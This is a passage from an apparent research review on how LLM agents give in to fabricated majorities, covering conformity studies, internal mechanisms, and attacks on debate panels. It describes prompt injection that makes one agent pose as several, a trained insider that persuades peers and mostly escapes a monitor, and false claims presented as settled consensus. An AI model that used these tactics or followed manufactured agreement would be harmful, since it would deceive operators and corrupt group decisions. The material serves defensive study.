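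Other experiments have had conflicting results on dissent. Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a different wrong answer, and this markedly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two families most prone to it. In BenchForm, one dissenter among six peers who had earned trust raised Qwen2 72B's conformity from about 30% to 40%. Soffer and colleagues mention two more studies with opposite results, one on visual tasks and one on multiple-choice questions. It would be unwise to rely on a single dissenter to reduce conformity until someone explains why these results differ.

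When peers carry group labels and the wrong majority belongs to the agent's own group, a correct ally from the other group increases conformity. Averaged across the three kinds of label, conformity was 16.7% without an ally, 16.4% with a correct ally from the agent's own group, and 21.4% with one from the other group. Where the labels were AI and human, conformity to an AI majority was 17.4% when no one opposed it and 20.0% when one human gave the right answer. With credentials, conformity reached 35.8% when the majority had one and the correct ally didn't, the highest rate in the experiment.

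A correct answer from an outsider can therefore make an agent more likely to follow the wrong majority, perhaps because it draws attention to the group the others share. An attacker who can't silence an honest critic may benefit from making the critic look like an outsider. However, when the wrong majority came from the other group, a correct ally from the agent's own group cut conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

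### What the peers write

In Soffer and colleagues' study, the peers answered with only a letter. Real posts contain reasons, and an attacker can choose each post's author, length and style. Ko and colleagues varied all three.

The paper calls its first factor perceived expertise, but "quality of argument" might be a better name, because the deciding agent had to judge the arguments from their text alone, without knowing which model wrote them. With three of the five peers as adversaries, a deciding agent running on Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on the exam questions when the adversaries ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A deciding agent running on the 14B model scored 31.3% against adversaries on the same model and 37.4% against adversaries on the 7B model. Attackers can therefore expect to gain by using a better model than their target's. This is usually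 possible, because most deployed agents don't run on the best model available.

Longer arguments also made an adversary more effective. Ko and colleagues set one adversary against four honest peers and expanded its one-sentence reason in stages to three paragraphs. On BBQ, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B hardly reacted when the text was unclear but lost around 10 points when the text contained the answer. Ko and colleagues conclude that one verbose peer can be as disruptive as a bigger adversarial group. This is roughly true for the 7B model, which also lost about 3 points to a second adversary with a short reason when the text contained the answer. On the same kind of question, the 14B model lost 16 to 18 points to a second adversary, clearly more than it lost to the extra paragraphs. The effects of length and content are also hard to separate, since three paragraphs have room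 for several false reasons.

Style had the least consistent effect. The adversaries stressed their own credibility, set out formal logic and evidence, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made three adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and on some BBQ questions they made them slightly less so. Qwen2.5 14B was more susceptible. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered its accuracy in all the exam subjects, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on BBQ questions with unclear text, but none of them worked when the text gave the answer. Results from two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for the suggestion that better models are more susceptible to rhetoric.

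Tone can affect conformity even when participants give no argument. Zhu and colleagues had their participants state the same wrong answer plainly, in ordinary conversational phrases, with confidence or with hesitation. Conversational phrasing increased conformity over bare answers, and confident phrasing increased it further. Hesitation helped Gemma 2 and Llama 3 resist, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more to hesitant participants than to neutral ones. Posts that read like ordinary conversation are therefore more effective for an attacker than a series of identical bare answers, and they are also harder to recognise as copies.

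### Agreement within one model family

Ko and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5 14B was sometimes a more effective adversary against Qwen agents than GPT-4o, the stronger model. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 25.2% when facing three GPT-4o adversaries and 22.6% when facing adversaries from its own family. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments persuade an agent better when they resemble what it would have written. On BBQ, however, the GPT-4o adversaries were more effective against the same agent.

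Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, make a far stronger claim about family resemblance. They studied chains of three agents: one proposes an answer, a second checks it, and a third reads both and decides. They ran 12,804 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in various positions. Suppose the first agent has made a mistake. Let $B$ be the chance that the checker corrects it, $\tau$ the chance that the deciding agent rejects a valid correction, and $\sigma$ the chance that it keeps the mistake when the checker has missed it too. The chance that the mistake survives is then

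$$\mu = \sigma(1-B) + \tau B$$

An accurate checker is of little use if the deciding agent trusts the wrong party. If the checker catches 80% of mistakes, and the deciding agent keeps 90% of the mistakes the checker misses and rejects 30% of valid corrections, then $\mu = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.42$. So 42% of mistakes remain, compared with 20% if the checker acted alone. To improve on the checker, the deciding agent would have to reject fewer than 2.5% of valid corrections.

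The "law" also holds that when agents come from one family and tend to trust others of that family, adding more of them drives the chance of error towards certainty. To get this result, Shehata and Li multiply the right-hand side by a factor $\Lambda$, which can reach about 2 for agents of the same family. But they define $\Lambda$ as the observed error rate divided by the rate that the formula predicts, so the new equation fits by construction. If $B$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ came from the same runs as $\mu$, the original formula would already hold exactly and $\Lambda$ would be 1, so a value of 2 would suggest a mismatch in the measurements. The paper's formula for many agents also falls short of the 100% error rate stated in the theorem. At the paper's own threshold, with $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.45 and $\Lambda$ at 2, it levels off at 90%.

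The measurements may still be informative without the theory. GPT-5.4's $\sigma$ rose from 7.5% on simple logic tasks to 46.0% on tasks involving whole software repositories, which agrees with the other evidence that models follow others more when the work is hard. But $\sigma$ also counts cases in which the deciding agent would have made the same mistake alone, and those also become more common on harder tasks. The same problem affects the claim about family loyalty. Kim and colleagues found that models from one company share many errors, so an agent that sides with a wrong answer from a model in its own family may find it convincing for the same reasons that model did. Separating following from independent error would require comparing the deciding agent's final answer with the one it gives before seeing any others.

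### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason first is the most effective change in Soffer and colleagues' results. When they told models to explain their answer before giving it, average conformity on the same questions fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Most effects of group labels shrank and were no longer significant. The harm from an outsider ally also disappeared on average, though a little remained under the Blue and Green labels. For the four large models, conformity was 2.6% with no ally and 1.2% with one. Weng and colleagues asked two models to double-check their answers, which also lowered most of the models' conformity rates.

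OpenAI's o4-mini, which is designed to reason before it answers, did much worse than this in Ko and colleagues' tests. On the BBQ questions about race with unclear text, it withstood two adversaries almost perfectly, then fell to 66.8% at three and 27.8% at five. Differences between the tests partly reconcile the two results. Soffer and colleagues asked questions that the model had already solved, and the peers gave no reasons, so a model that worked through the problem again would usually reach its old answer. The BBQ questions leave little to work through, and five peers supply arguments for inferring something the text doesn't say. Reasoning seems to protect an agent where it can derive the answer for itself, but an agent can rarely determine whether an unfamiliar package is safe by reasoning alone.

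Soffer and colleagues also cite *Easier to Mislead than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a consensus, whether it was correct or incorrect. If that is right, part of the improvement is a general resistance to consensus, which would hurt an agent that needs its peers to correct it. Reasoning also costs money, and a company that turns it off to save on a high-volume agent would lose the protection.

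### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can look fairly robust in one test and almost helpless in another. Soffer and colleagues and Ko and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 14B on questions from MMLU-Pro and required an answer without an explanation. In Soffer and colleagues' test, the model adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers between 32% and 40% of the time. In Ko and colleagues' test, it lost between 73% and 84% of its accuracy when faced with five unanimous adversaries, depending on the subject.

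A few differences in design probably explain most of this gap. Ko and colleagues' adversaries argued for their answer. Their prompt also told the deciding agent to base its choice on the other agents' responses and merge them into one conclusion, which comes close to ordering it to go along with them. Soffer and colleagues told the model only that its turn had come. Builders of agents that summarise a panel's advice do write instructions like Ko and colleagues', but some of the conformity measured with such a prompt is obedience to the user, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would show how much.

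The studies also count different things.

| Study | What the peers provide | What counts | Result when all peers are wrong or agree on the less favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | A word | Change in how often the model picks the peers' word | Rise of 0 to 49 points, ten peers |
| Soffer and colleagues | A letter | Adopting the peers' answer on a question solved alone | 13.3%, or 6.7% with reasoning |
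| Weng and colleagues | An answer | Any wrong answer on a question solved alone | 23.5%, five large models |
| Ko and colleagues | An answer and a reason | Accuracy over all questions | 75.0% falls to 41.5%, GPT-4o on social science |

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the target gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. Soffer and colleagues' measure is the closest to this, because an attacker usually wants one particular answer. Weng and colleagues' measure also counts cases in which the model drops its answer for a third option, which would be useless to someone promoting one package. Ko and colleagues' accuracy figures mix questions the model knows with questions it would have guessed, and guesses are easy to change. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's largest figures come from choices that were close to begin with.

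The choice of questions matters at least as much as the scoring. All four studies average over a fixed set that includes many questions on which the model is confident and rarely changes its answer. An attacker who can choose when to act will wait for a decision on which the agent has no firm view, so the average rates are probably too low for that attacker. On the other hand, the models in these studies had to answer a quiz in one turn and could not check anything. An agent on the package board can open the package and read the code, although after five approvals it may decide that this isn't worth doing.

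## Why a model that can find the right answer still gives way

An agent that opens the package and finds the malicious code may install it anyway. In recent experiments, models gave wrong answers that someone else had proposed, even when they could solve the problem alone or had rejected the same answer in a separate check.

### How a proposed answer displaces the model's own

The most detailed account is *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which reports more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models. In the main test, the model saw a problem and one proposed answer, presented either as a statement from the user or as the output of a tool such as a calculator. None of the trials used a group of peers, so applying the account to groups is an inference.

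Suppose the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model favours some answers over others before the report arrives. Kawada and Kellis measured this starting point by computing the probability the model gives each possible answer when the prompt contains no suggestion. If $q(y)$ is that probability for an answer $y$, and $p(y)$ is its probability after the report, then approximately

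$$p(y)\;\propto\; q(y)^{w}\,e^{\phi(y)}$$

The exponent $w$ is the weight the model gives to its own starting point. The term $\phi$ boosts the proposed answer and is zero for every other answer. A reader who follows Bayes' rule has $w = 1$, because the rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence without otherwise changing them. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

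Suppose a model starts out favouring 127 over 137 by 100,000 to 1 and has $w = 0.4$. The report shrinks that lead to $100{,}000^{0.4}$, or 100 to 1. The measured boosts ran from 7 to 36, and a boost of 7 multiplies the odds of 137 by about 1,100, so the model now favours 137 by 11 to 1. A Bayesian reader with the same boost would still favour 127 by about 91 to 1.

The reduced weight therefore matters most for a model that starts out confident and right. A model that favoured 127 by only 9 to 1 would switch even with $w = 1$, because the boost is large. The formula is less exact for answers that nobody proposed, since some of the boost also goes to nearby numbers, including the correct one.

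A weight below 1 can be justified if a model's probabilities are overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain why the weight depended on the source of the proposed answer. The weight was 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came from the user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, and it was lower for the tool in all nine models. If a tool is more reliable than a user, its answer should get a bigger boost, but that is no reason to put less weight on the model's initial probabilities.

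An attacker gains most by proposing a mistake that the model was already inclined to make. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong answers that were about equally far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own common mistake 65.4% of the time and the others 6.4% of the time. Related models share many mistakes, which may be part of why peers from the same model family can be persuasive. All nine models also accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user only claimed to believe it. The median difference was about 18 percentage points. On the package board, a post that claims a test result would probably work better than one that offers an opinion, whether or not anyone ran the test.

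Being able to solve a problem gave a model only limited protection. Suggesting a wrong answer close to the correct one cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% in one group of problems that a model could usually solve, and from 100% to 40.8% in another. On problems that were almost impossible for the model, the same kind of suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it showed roughly where the right answer was. An agent that learned to ignore every suggestion would lose that benefit.

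### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether a model's own check protects it, using logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solution must meet all of them. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only means going through the list.

Twelve models were given a puzzle with a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. Asked to solve the puzzle, they each returned the invalid proposal between 93% and 100% of the time. Asked to judge the proposal, with room to work through it, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. Each model still returned at least 93% of the proposals it had rejected. Qwen3 32B rejected every invalid proposal when judging and returned all of them when solving.

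This result is striking, but the check and the answer took place in separate trials, so a model's own rejection wasn't in its context when it answered. An agent that has just written "this package is malicious" might do better. The check that let models write out their working also contained only invalid proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. When the models checked individual conditions, on both valid and invalid cases, eleven of them scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing gives 50%. Some were evidently weaker checkers than the first figures suggest. A model that can't find a solution also gives up little accuracy by repeating the one in the prompt. Ministral 3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

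The pattern was similar but less extreme in physics and molecular biology. In the eighteen combinations of model and task for which Kawada and Kellis had informative checks, models that had rejected a wrong answer still used it between 42% and 99% of the time, and more than 80% of the time in thirteen of the eighteen. Rejecting an answer measurably reduced its use only in the task where checking took the least effort, which was comparing two DNA strands position by position.

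More reasoning helped the one model that did much of it. Gemma 4 31B used a wrong answer 93% of the time when it had to reply briefly. When it had room to reason, it did so 45% of the time after short reasoning and 21% after long reasoning. Ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) available for reasoning. These results suggest that giving a model room to reason isn't enough unless the model uses it. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity halved when they told models to explain their answer first.

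### Where in the network this happens

A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers. To find where in the stack a proposed answer affects the model's preference, Kawada and Kellis copied parts of the model's internal state from a run with one proposed answer into a run with another, and checked which copies changed the final preference. In the earlier layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the preference depended mainly on the state at the position of the proposed answer in the prompt. About 79% of the way through the stack, the state at the position where the model would begin its own answer became more important. In Qwen3 8B, the same shift happened at 81%.

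They also blocked the flow of information from the proposed answer to later positions. In seven models, doing this in the layers roughly 62% to 88% of the way through the stack removed 39% to 71% of the proposed answer's influence. In Llama, it returned the wrong answer's probability close to its level without any suggestion. Proposing a wrong answer raised that answer about nine times as much as it lowered the correct one. The correct answer apparently remains available inside the model, but the proposed answer overtakes it.

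A model can also represent the result of a check without using it to decide. In arithmetic, a wrong last digit is enough to rule out an answer. Kawada and Kellis could read from the internal states of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B whether a proposed answer passed this test, and could do so slightly better in Llama. When they pushed each model's state along the direction that encodes the result, Gemma's acceptance of proposed answers rose from 37% to 53% over the range of pushes, but Llama's hardly changed, so Llama doesn't use the result to decide.

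This also limits what we can learn by asking the model for its reasons. Before answering, Llama called the proposed value correct on 58 of 60 problems, yet it adopted the value on only 28. When the researchers altered its internal state so that it adopted none, its verdict before answering stayed the same, but its verdict afterwards became "incorrect" on all 60. Investigators of a bad installation should therefore put little trust in the agent's account of why it went ahead.

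### Correct working before a wrong answer

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for the same split between reasoning and answer in commercial models under group pressure. They did 22,500 runs across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with peers that existed only as text in the prompt.

Each model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through system logs. The prompt always opened with a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. In most runs, it also listed one to five AI models as auditors who would correct the model's errors. If there were two or more auditors, the prompt included a claim that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong identifier. It gave no opinion for a single auditor. The background text came from three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for AI assistants), SWE-bench (reports of software problems)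 and Multi-Challenge (long conversations).

Shehata and Li measured what they call internal validity by having a model from another company read each reasoning trace without knowing how many auditors there were. The model gave a trace 1 point if it cited none of the log facts and 5 if it cited all three, and Shehata and Li divided the score by 5.

| Model and background text | Accuracy, no auditors | Accuracy, two auditors agree | Working score, no auditors | Working score, two auditors agree |
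|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 23% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 43% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 9% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 83% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 59% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 59% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

*Calculated from the results of Shehata and Li. The working score is their internal validity.*

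Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong identifier, no matter how many auditors the prompt named, so not all leading models from the same period show this effect.

The first row is the main evidence that a model can reason correctly before giving a wrong answer. To produce a score of 0.68, the wrong runs must have averaged at least 2.9 points, even if every correct run earned the full 5. Many of them therefore cited at least some of the right facts. But a run can cite the facts without linking them correctly, and the score doesn't measure whether the model reached the right identifier before dropping it.

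GAIA shows a more serious problem with the measure. With no auditors, GPT-5.4 had a working score of only 0.21, although all of its answers were right. It evidently solved the task without writing down the steps, so the score measures how much working the model shows. With five auditors, its score was again 0.21 and its accuracy was 53%, but the gap of about −0.3 isn't evidence that it got answers right without working them out. Shehata and Li accept this limit and rely on the gap only where the model writes out its working when no auditors are pressing it. That leaves GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench and, judging by the table, Gemini.

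Shehata and Li go further and say the model knowingly states a falsehood to appease the group, but their data can't establish a motive. The prompt introduced the auditors as reviewers who correct errors, so a model might reasonably treat their unanimous view as evidence that its own reasoning was wrong.

### Approval, acceptance or anchoring

Kawada and Kellis's formula describes how a proposed answer wins, but not why models came to behave this way. Training for approval may have taught them to agree. The most direct test would expose the same model to the same crowd before and after that training. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing base models with instruction-trained versions, and their results suggested the opposite, although instruction training covers much more than approval.

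The arithmetic results also fit poorly with the approval account. If models had mainly learned to please users, a user's suggestion should sway them more than a calculator's, but all nine models adopted wrong answers more often from the tool. This is only moderate evidence, because the preference for tools reversed in two Llama models when other kinds of problem were included. Shehata and Li cite Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* (2026), among other work, for the finding that simulated disagreement from peers suppresses features of sound reasoning inside a model. That would describe what happens under pressure without showing that approval training causes it. Approval training may still matter in a debate, as Yao and colleagues' results suggested, but there is little evidence that it explains why an agent believes five posts on a board.

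Normative conformity has better support, at least when the prompt describes an audience. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. They assigned each model a preference and told it that other participants preferred the opposite fruit. The vote was secret in one version, while in the other everyone would see the model's name and vote. Making the vote public adds no information about the fruit, so any difference between the versions is hard to explain as a use of evidence.

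Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. Telling the model that its vote would count in a performance review increased conformity in five, including GPT-5.1, which had barely responded to the public vote. The prospect of working with the same people again also increased it in four. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes, and Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time in the public vote. In a related test, an invented history of others backing a particular speaker made four models more likely to follow that speaker, so an attacker might use some false identities just to back another.

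These results are weaker evidence about cases with a right answer. The model loses nothing by giving up an assigned preference for apples, and it may just be acting as a polite colleague would. Bito and colleagues also compared the internal changes that the public vote and better-informed peers produced in Llama 3.1 70B. The two changes pointed in different directions in the earlier layers, which could mean that the model has separate mechanisms for them. But the prompts also differed in wording, which alone would cause some difference. The analysis covers one model and is still in progress.

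The simplest explanation is anchoring, in which any number or answer in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it, whoever it comes from. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested this by giving models an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varying one neighbour's opinion, and measuring how far the model moved for each point the neighbour moved. A score of 0 means the model ignores the neighbour, and 1 means it follows completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.47 when the number came from a neighbour and 0.50 when it had no stated source. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.11 and 0.09.

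If a bare number sways a model as much as a peer does, a purely social explanation can't be right. However, Yang reports this comparison for only two models and one neighbour at a time. When five neighbours replaced one, Claude's score rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. There was no matching test with five bare numbers, so the increase could come from social influence, from seeing more numbers, or both.

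Other results suggest that anchoring alone is not the explanation. In Shehata and Li's experiments, the wrong identifier was in every prompt, but without auditors the models adopted it at most 2% of the time. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 never adopted it without auditors, but did so in 74% of runs when told that two auditors had agreed on it. That statement presumably repeated the identifier, but one more mention alone seems unlikely to have had such a large effect. Kawada and Kellis kept a wrong number in the same place in the prompt but attributed it to an unrelated problem. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance of the number fell from 86% to 33%, and the number's extra influence on the answer almost disappeared. Qwen instead raised the unrelated number more than the proposed one.

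The results best fit the explanation that models treat a proposed answer to their question as strong evidence, and a report that others agree with it as even stronger evidence. When the prompt describes an audience, pressure from that audience adds to the effect. Nobody on the package board is watching how the agent decides, so most of the danger there probably comes from the agent giving too much weight to what it reads.

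### What each explanation predicts for defence

| Explanation | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives its own answer too little weight | More working, and software that acts on the result of a check | A check whose result the model can ignore |
| Training for approval | Rewards that don't favour agreement | Hiding the agent's vote from its peers |
| Normative conformity | Secret votes, and no mention of reviews or future teamwork | Better information about the question |
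| Anchoring | Keeping proposed answers out of the prompt until the agent has its own | Removing the peers' names |

Secret votes are easy to run, and a company that runs a panel of agents has little reason not to use them. They would not help an agent that reads a public board, because that agent already has no audience.

Having the agent answer before it reads anyone else's view looks more promising. It would keep the agent from anchoring on the first answer it reads, and Deutsch and Gerard's students made far fewer errors when they wrote down their own answer first. But it may protect models less than it protected students. In the formula, the model already favours an answer and then discounts it, and in Yao and colleagues' tests, models that had gone through later training gave up their answers more readily after an objection. The software around the agent may therefore have to keep the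 agent's original answer, just as it would have to block the installation itself when a check finds malicious code.

A developer choosing a resistant model should also test it against groups. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed a single neighbour the most of the five models in Yang's main comparison, but written arguments from five neighbours had little effect on it. Claude Opus 4.8 followed a single neighbour the least but responded the most to a group's written arguments. A test with only one neighbour would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for this attack.

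## Fabricated majorities inside debates and advisory panels

A debate gives an attacker several chances to sway the same agent, because each agent reads the others' answers in each new round. The usual design comes from Du and colleagues (2024). Each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, the software adds the other agents' latest answers and arguments to each agent's prompt and asks the agent to re-examine its reasoning and update its answer, so every honest member is a deciding agent during the rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the panel takes a majority vote.

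In an advisory panel, a leader makes the decision. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), the leader consults its advisers for up to five turns and announces a preliminary decision. The software then prompts the leader to reconsider before committing to a final decision. Other panels debate only when their members disagree. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, agents post their first answers to a shared memory and skip the debate if one answer has enough support, for example 80%.

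| Stage | What an attacker could control |
|---|---|
| First answers | A document that one member reads |
| Exchange of messages | One member, or the channel that carries the messages |
| Decision to stop debating | Enough first answers to make a debate look unnecessary |
| Final decision | The leader, the vote count or a verifier |

To prevent a debate at an 80% threshold, an attacker would need four agreeing voices for every honest dissenter. That would be hard to arrange on a closed panel but easier on a board where anyone can post.

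Engineers have long built systems that tolerate a Byzantine agent, a group member that may send arbitrary or deliberately misleading messages. The classical condition is $N \ge 3f+1$, where $N$ is the group size and $f$ the number of Byzantine members, so a group of four should tolerate one. But the condition assumes that each member counts once and that honest members follow fixed rules that messages cannot change. Either assumption can fail in a debate between language models.

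### One agent that speaks as several

*MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) attacks the first assumption. The attacker plants an instruction in outside material that one of four panel members reads. That member then writes a message that looks like answers from several agents, all confidently supporting the same wrong result. This is prompt injection against the first agent, but the other three see only the manufactured consensus, not the planted instruction.

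The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and invented two extra participants. The panel also used moonshot-v1-32k, a conventional model. Cui and Du tested this mixed panel on math problems of several difficulty levels and on questions about logical fallacies. They also tested a panel that used only Qwen1.5 32B.

| Panel and questions | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|
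| Mixed panel, mathematics at level 4 | 100% | 26.7% |
| Mixed panel, logical fallacies | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen1.5 32B panel, logical fallacies | 94% | 78% |

The attack also tripled the agents' output, from about 27,000 to 85,000 tokens, as honest agents kept rechecking their work. An attacker can therefore raise a panel's costs even when the panel reaches the right answer.

The drops are large, but each test probably had only about 15 questions, since the mixed panel's scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth. If so, a score of 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Cui and Du also count any failure to answer correctly as a successful attack, so their figure of 56.7% for the two easiest levels includes wrong answers that the attacker didn't choose.

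It is also unclear how much of the damage the invented participants caused. The attacker took over an agent running on the stronger model. Without any attack, a panel of four moonshot agents scored only about 60% on the mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the mixed panel, so losing a good solver may explain part of the drop. A useful control would have had the compromised agent argue for the same wrong answer only in its own name. Instead, Cui and Du compared their attack with one that tells an agent to keep repeating its last action.

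By Cui and Du's count, three honest agents faced one compromised agent and two invented ones, so the attack produced a tie rather than a majority. It remained about as harmful when they enlarged the panel to six and still compromised only one member. They attribute this to the text around the false answers, which presents the invented agents as especially capable. Soffer and colleagues also found that unsupported credentials increased conformity, so the invented participants' status may have mattered as much as their number.

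Cui and Du describe a stronger version in which the attacker also intercepts honest messages. If the attacker intercepts the message to an honest agent from one of its two honest peers on the four-member panel, that agent reads one honest answer and two invented ones.

### An insider that predicts its audience

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* tested whether a single attacker can disrupt agreement more by learning how the other agents will react. It used the game where agents try to gather at one position on a line. A small network learned from 1,000 recorded games to predict where three honest agents would move next, and the attacker trained against its predictions. This attacker reduced agreement from 95% of games to 83%. An attacker that was only instructed to prevent agreement reduced it to 86%, and with 500 games per condition, the three-point difference could easily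 be chance. Groups with two stubborn honest agents and one neutral one agreed more often when an attacker was present.

The trained attacker in that game chose a position and inserted it into a fixed message. In *Persuasion from Within*, the attacker wrote its own messages and cut agreement in a similar game from 46% to 14%. In a second test, which is more relevant to fabricated majorities, the insider joined a debate and tried to persuade the honest agents of a particular wrong answer.

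Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5 9B debated exam questions from MMLU-Pro with an insider running on the smaller Qwen3 4B. The insider always supported its assigned wrong answer and could vary only its argument. The researchers did not count its vote, so it could succeed only by changing the honest agents' answers.

The attack starts with a model that imitates the honest agents, trained on about 3,000 recorded debates. The insider then practises against the imitation and earns a reward when the imitated agents move towards the wrong answer. In a live debate, it drafts several messages, predicts the response to each and sends

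$$m^\star=\arg\max_{m}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\hat P\left(\text{agent } i \text{ next gives } y^\dagger \mid m\right)$$

where $m$ is a candidate message, $B$ the set of honest agents, $y^\dagger$ the chosen wrong answer and $\hat P$ the imitation's prediction. From the second round on, the imitation predicted an honest agent's next answer correctly 82.7% of the time. A second sample from the honest agent's own model matched the recorded answer only slightly more often, 84.7% of the time, so there was little left to predict.

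| Insider | Accuracy of the honest agents | Debates in which a monitor identified the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | |
| Untrained model | 61.0% | |
| P-RL, the strongest earlier method | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Trained insider without live prediction | 31.9% | |
| Trained insider with live prediction | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The monitor was another language model that read the whole debate and tried to identify the insider. In 68.5% of debates, most of the honest agents chose the insider's answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider. The monitor also flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider, so an operator would learn very little from its flags.

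The insider learned through training to present derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, to assert that answer confidently and to claim that the group had already agreed on it. The last technique is the simplest form of fabricated majority, in which one agent reports an agreement that doesn't exist. The experiment doesn't measure how much each technique contributed, but training evidently favored claiming agreement.

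Three filters adapted from work on Byzantine agents raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents on recorded attacks worked better, bringing accuracy back to 68.8%. The training rewarded replies that matched the answer the same agent had given without an attacker. Accuracy without an attacker also rose slightly, to 71.3%. The defence also worked against P-RL, which was not included in the training. However, the researchers didn't retrain the insider after the honest agents had changed, as a determined attacker would.

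### A false claim presented as settled

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that consists entirely of a false report of agreement. One agent states something untrue as though it were common knowledge or expert consensus. In the paper's example, the agent recommends a software library that doesn't exist, the rest of the team adopts it without checking, and the finished program fails. On the package board, the equivalent would be a single post saying that everyone already uses the package.

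All agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each group received 100 questions from each of six tests. Each group had one of three structures. In the first, equals discussed the question and voted. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and collected the results. In the third, agents passed work down through layers, and a final agent checked it.

| Task | Equals who vote | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
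| Programming (HumanEval) | 84 → 55 | 72 → 61 | 76 → 66 |
| Biographies | 70 → 45 | 63 → 52 | 64 → 53 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96 → 67 | 93 → 84 | 94 → 73 |
| Arithmetic | 62 → 48 | 63 → 50 | 71 → 57 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 85 → 76 | 76 → 70 | 84 → 76 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 58 → 51 | 57 → 51 | 66 → 57 |

*Accuracy in percent, without an attacker and with one agent presenting false claims as settled, from the results of Xie and colleagues.*

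The average loss was 19 points when agents voted as equals, 12 when they were arranged in layers, and 9 when they had a coordinator. A coordinator limits how far one worker's claim can spread, but it is also the obvious target. Xie and colleagues placed the attacker at random, so the averages don't measure the loss when the attacker is always the coordinator.

The exam questions were affected least, perhaps because their answer options leave less room for an invented fact. In a programming task, one false premise can spoil everything a later agent builds on it.

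These results don't show that the appearance of consensus caused the harm. A plain false statement might have done as much, and Xie and colleagues report no accuracy figures for that case. They did test their detector, AgentXposed, on plain false statements. It infers personality traits from an agent's messages, watches for changes and then questions the agents. They measured it by F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers and false accusations. It scored above 89 out of 100 on plain false claims in groups with a coordinator, but only 71 on claims presented as settled.

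Across the three structures, the detector missed about a third of the agents that used the consensus attack, and between a fifth and a quarter of the agents it flagged were honest. All these tests used the MMLU exam questions, on which the attack did relatively little damage.

### One liar or two

A false claim could become more convincing as other agents repeat it, because later readers may mistake the repetition for independent support. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) followed individual claims through five rounds of discussion among six agents. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions. In one condition, a single agent planted false claims, and in another, two agents planted claims that supported each other.

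| | One liar | Two coordinated liars |
|---|---|---|
| False claims planted | 2,720 | 2,185 |
| Group accuracy | 78.1% or 78.6% | 90.3% or 81.7% |
| Share of claims that were false | 12.8% | 9.7% or 9.4% |
| Growth in false claims from first to last round | 28% | 12% |

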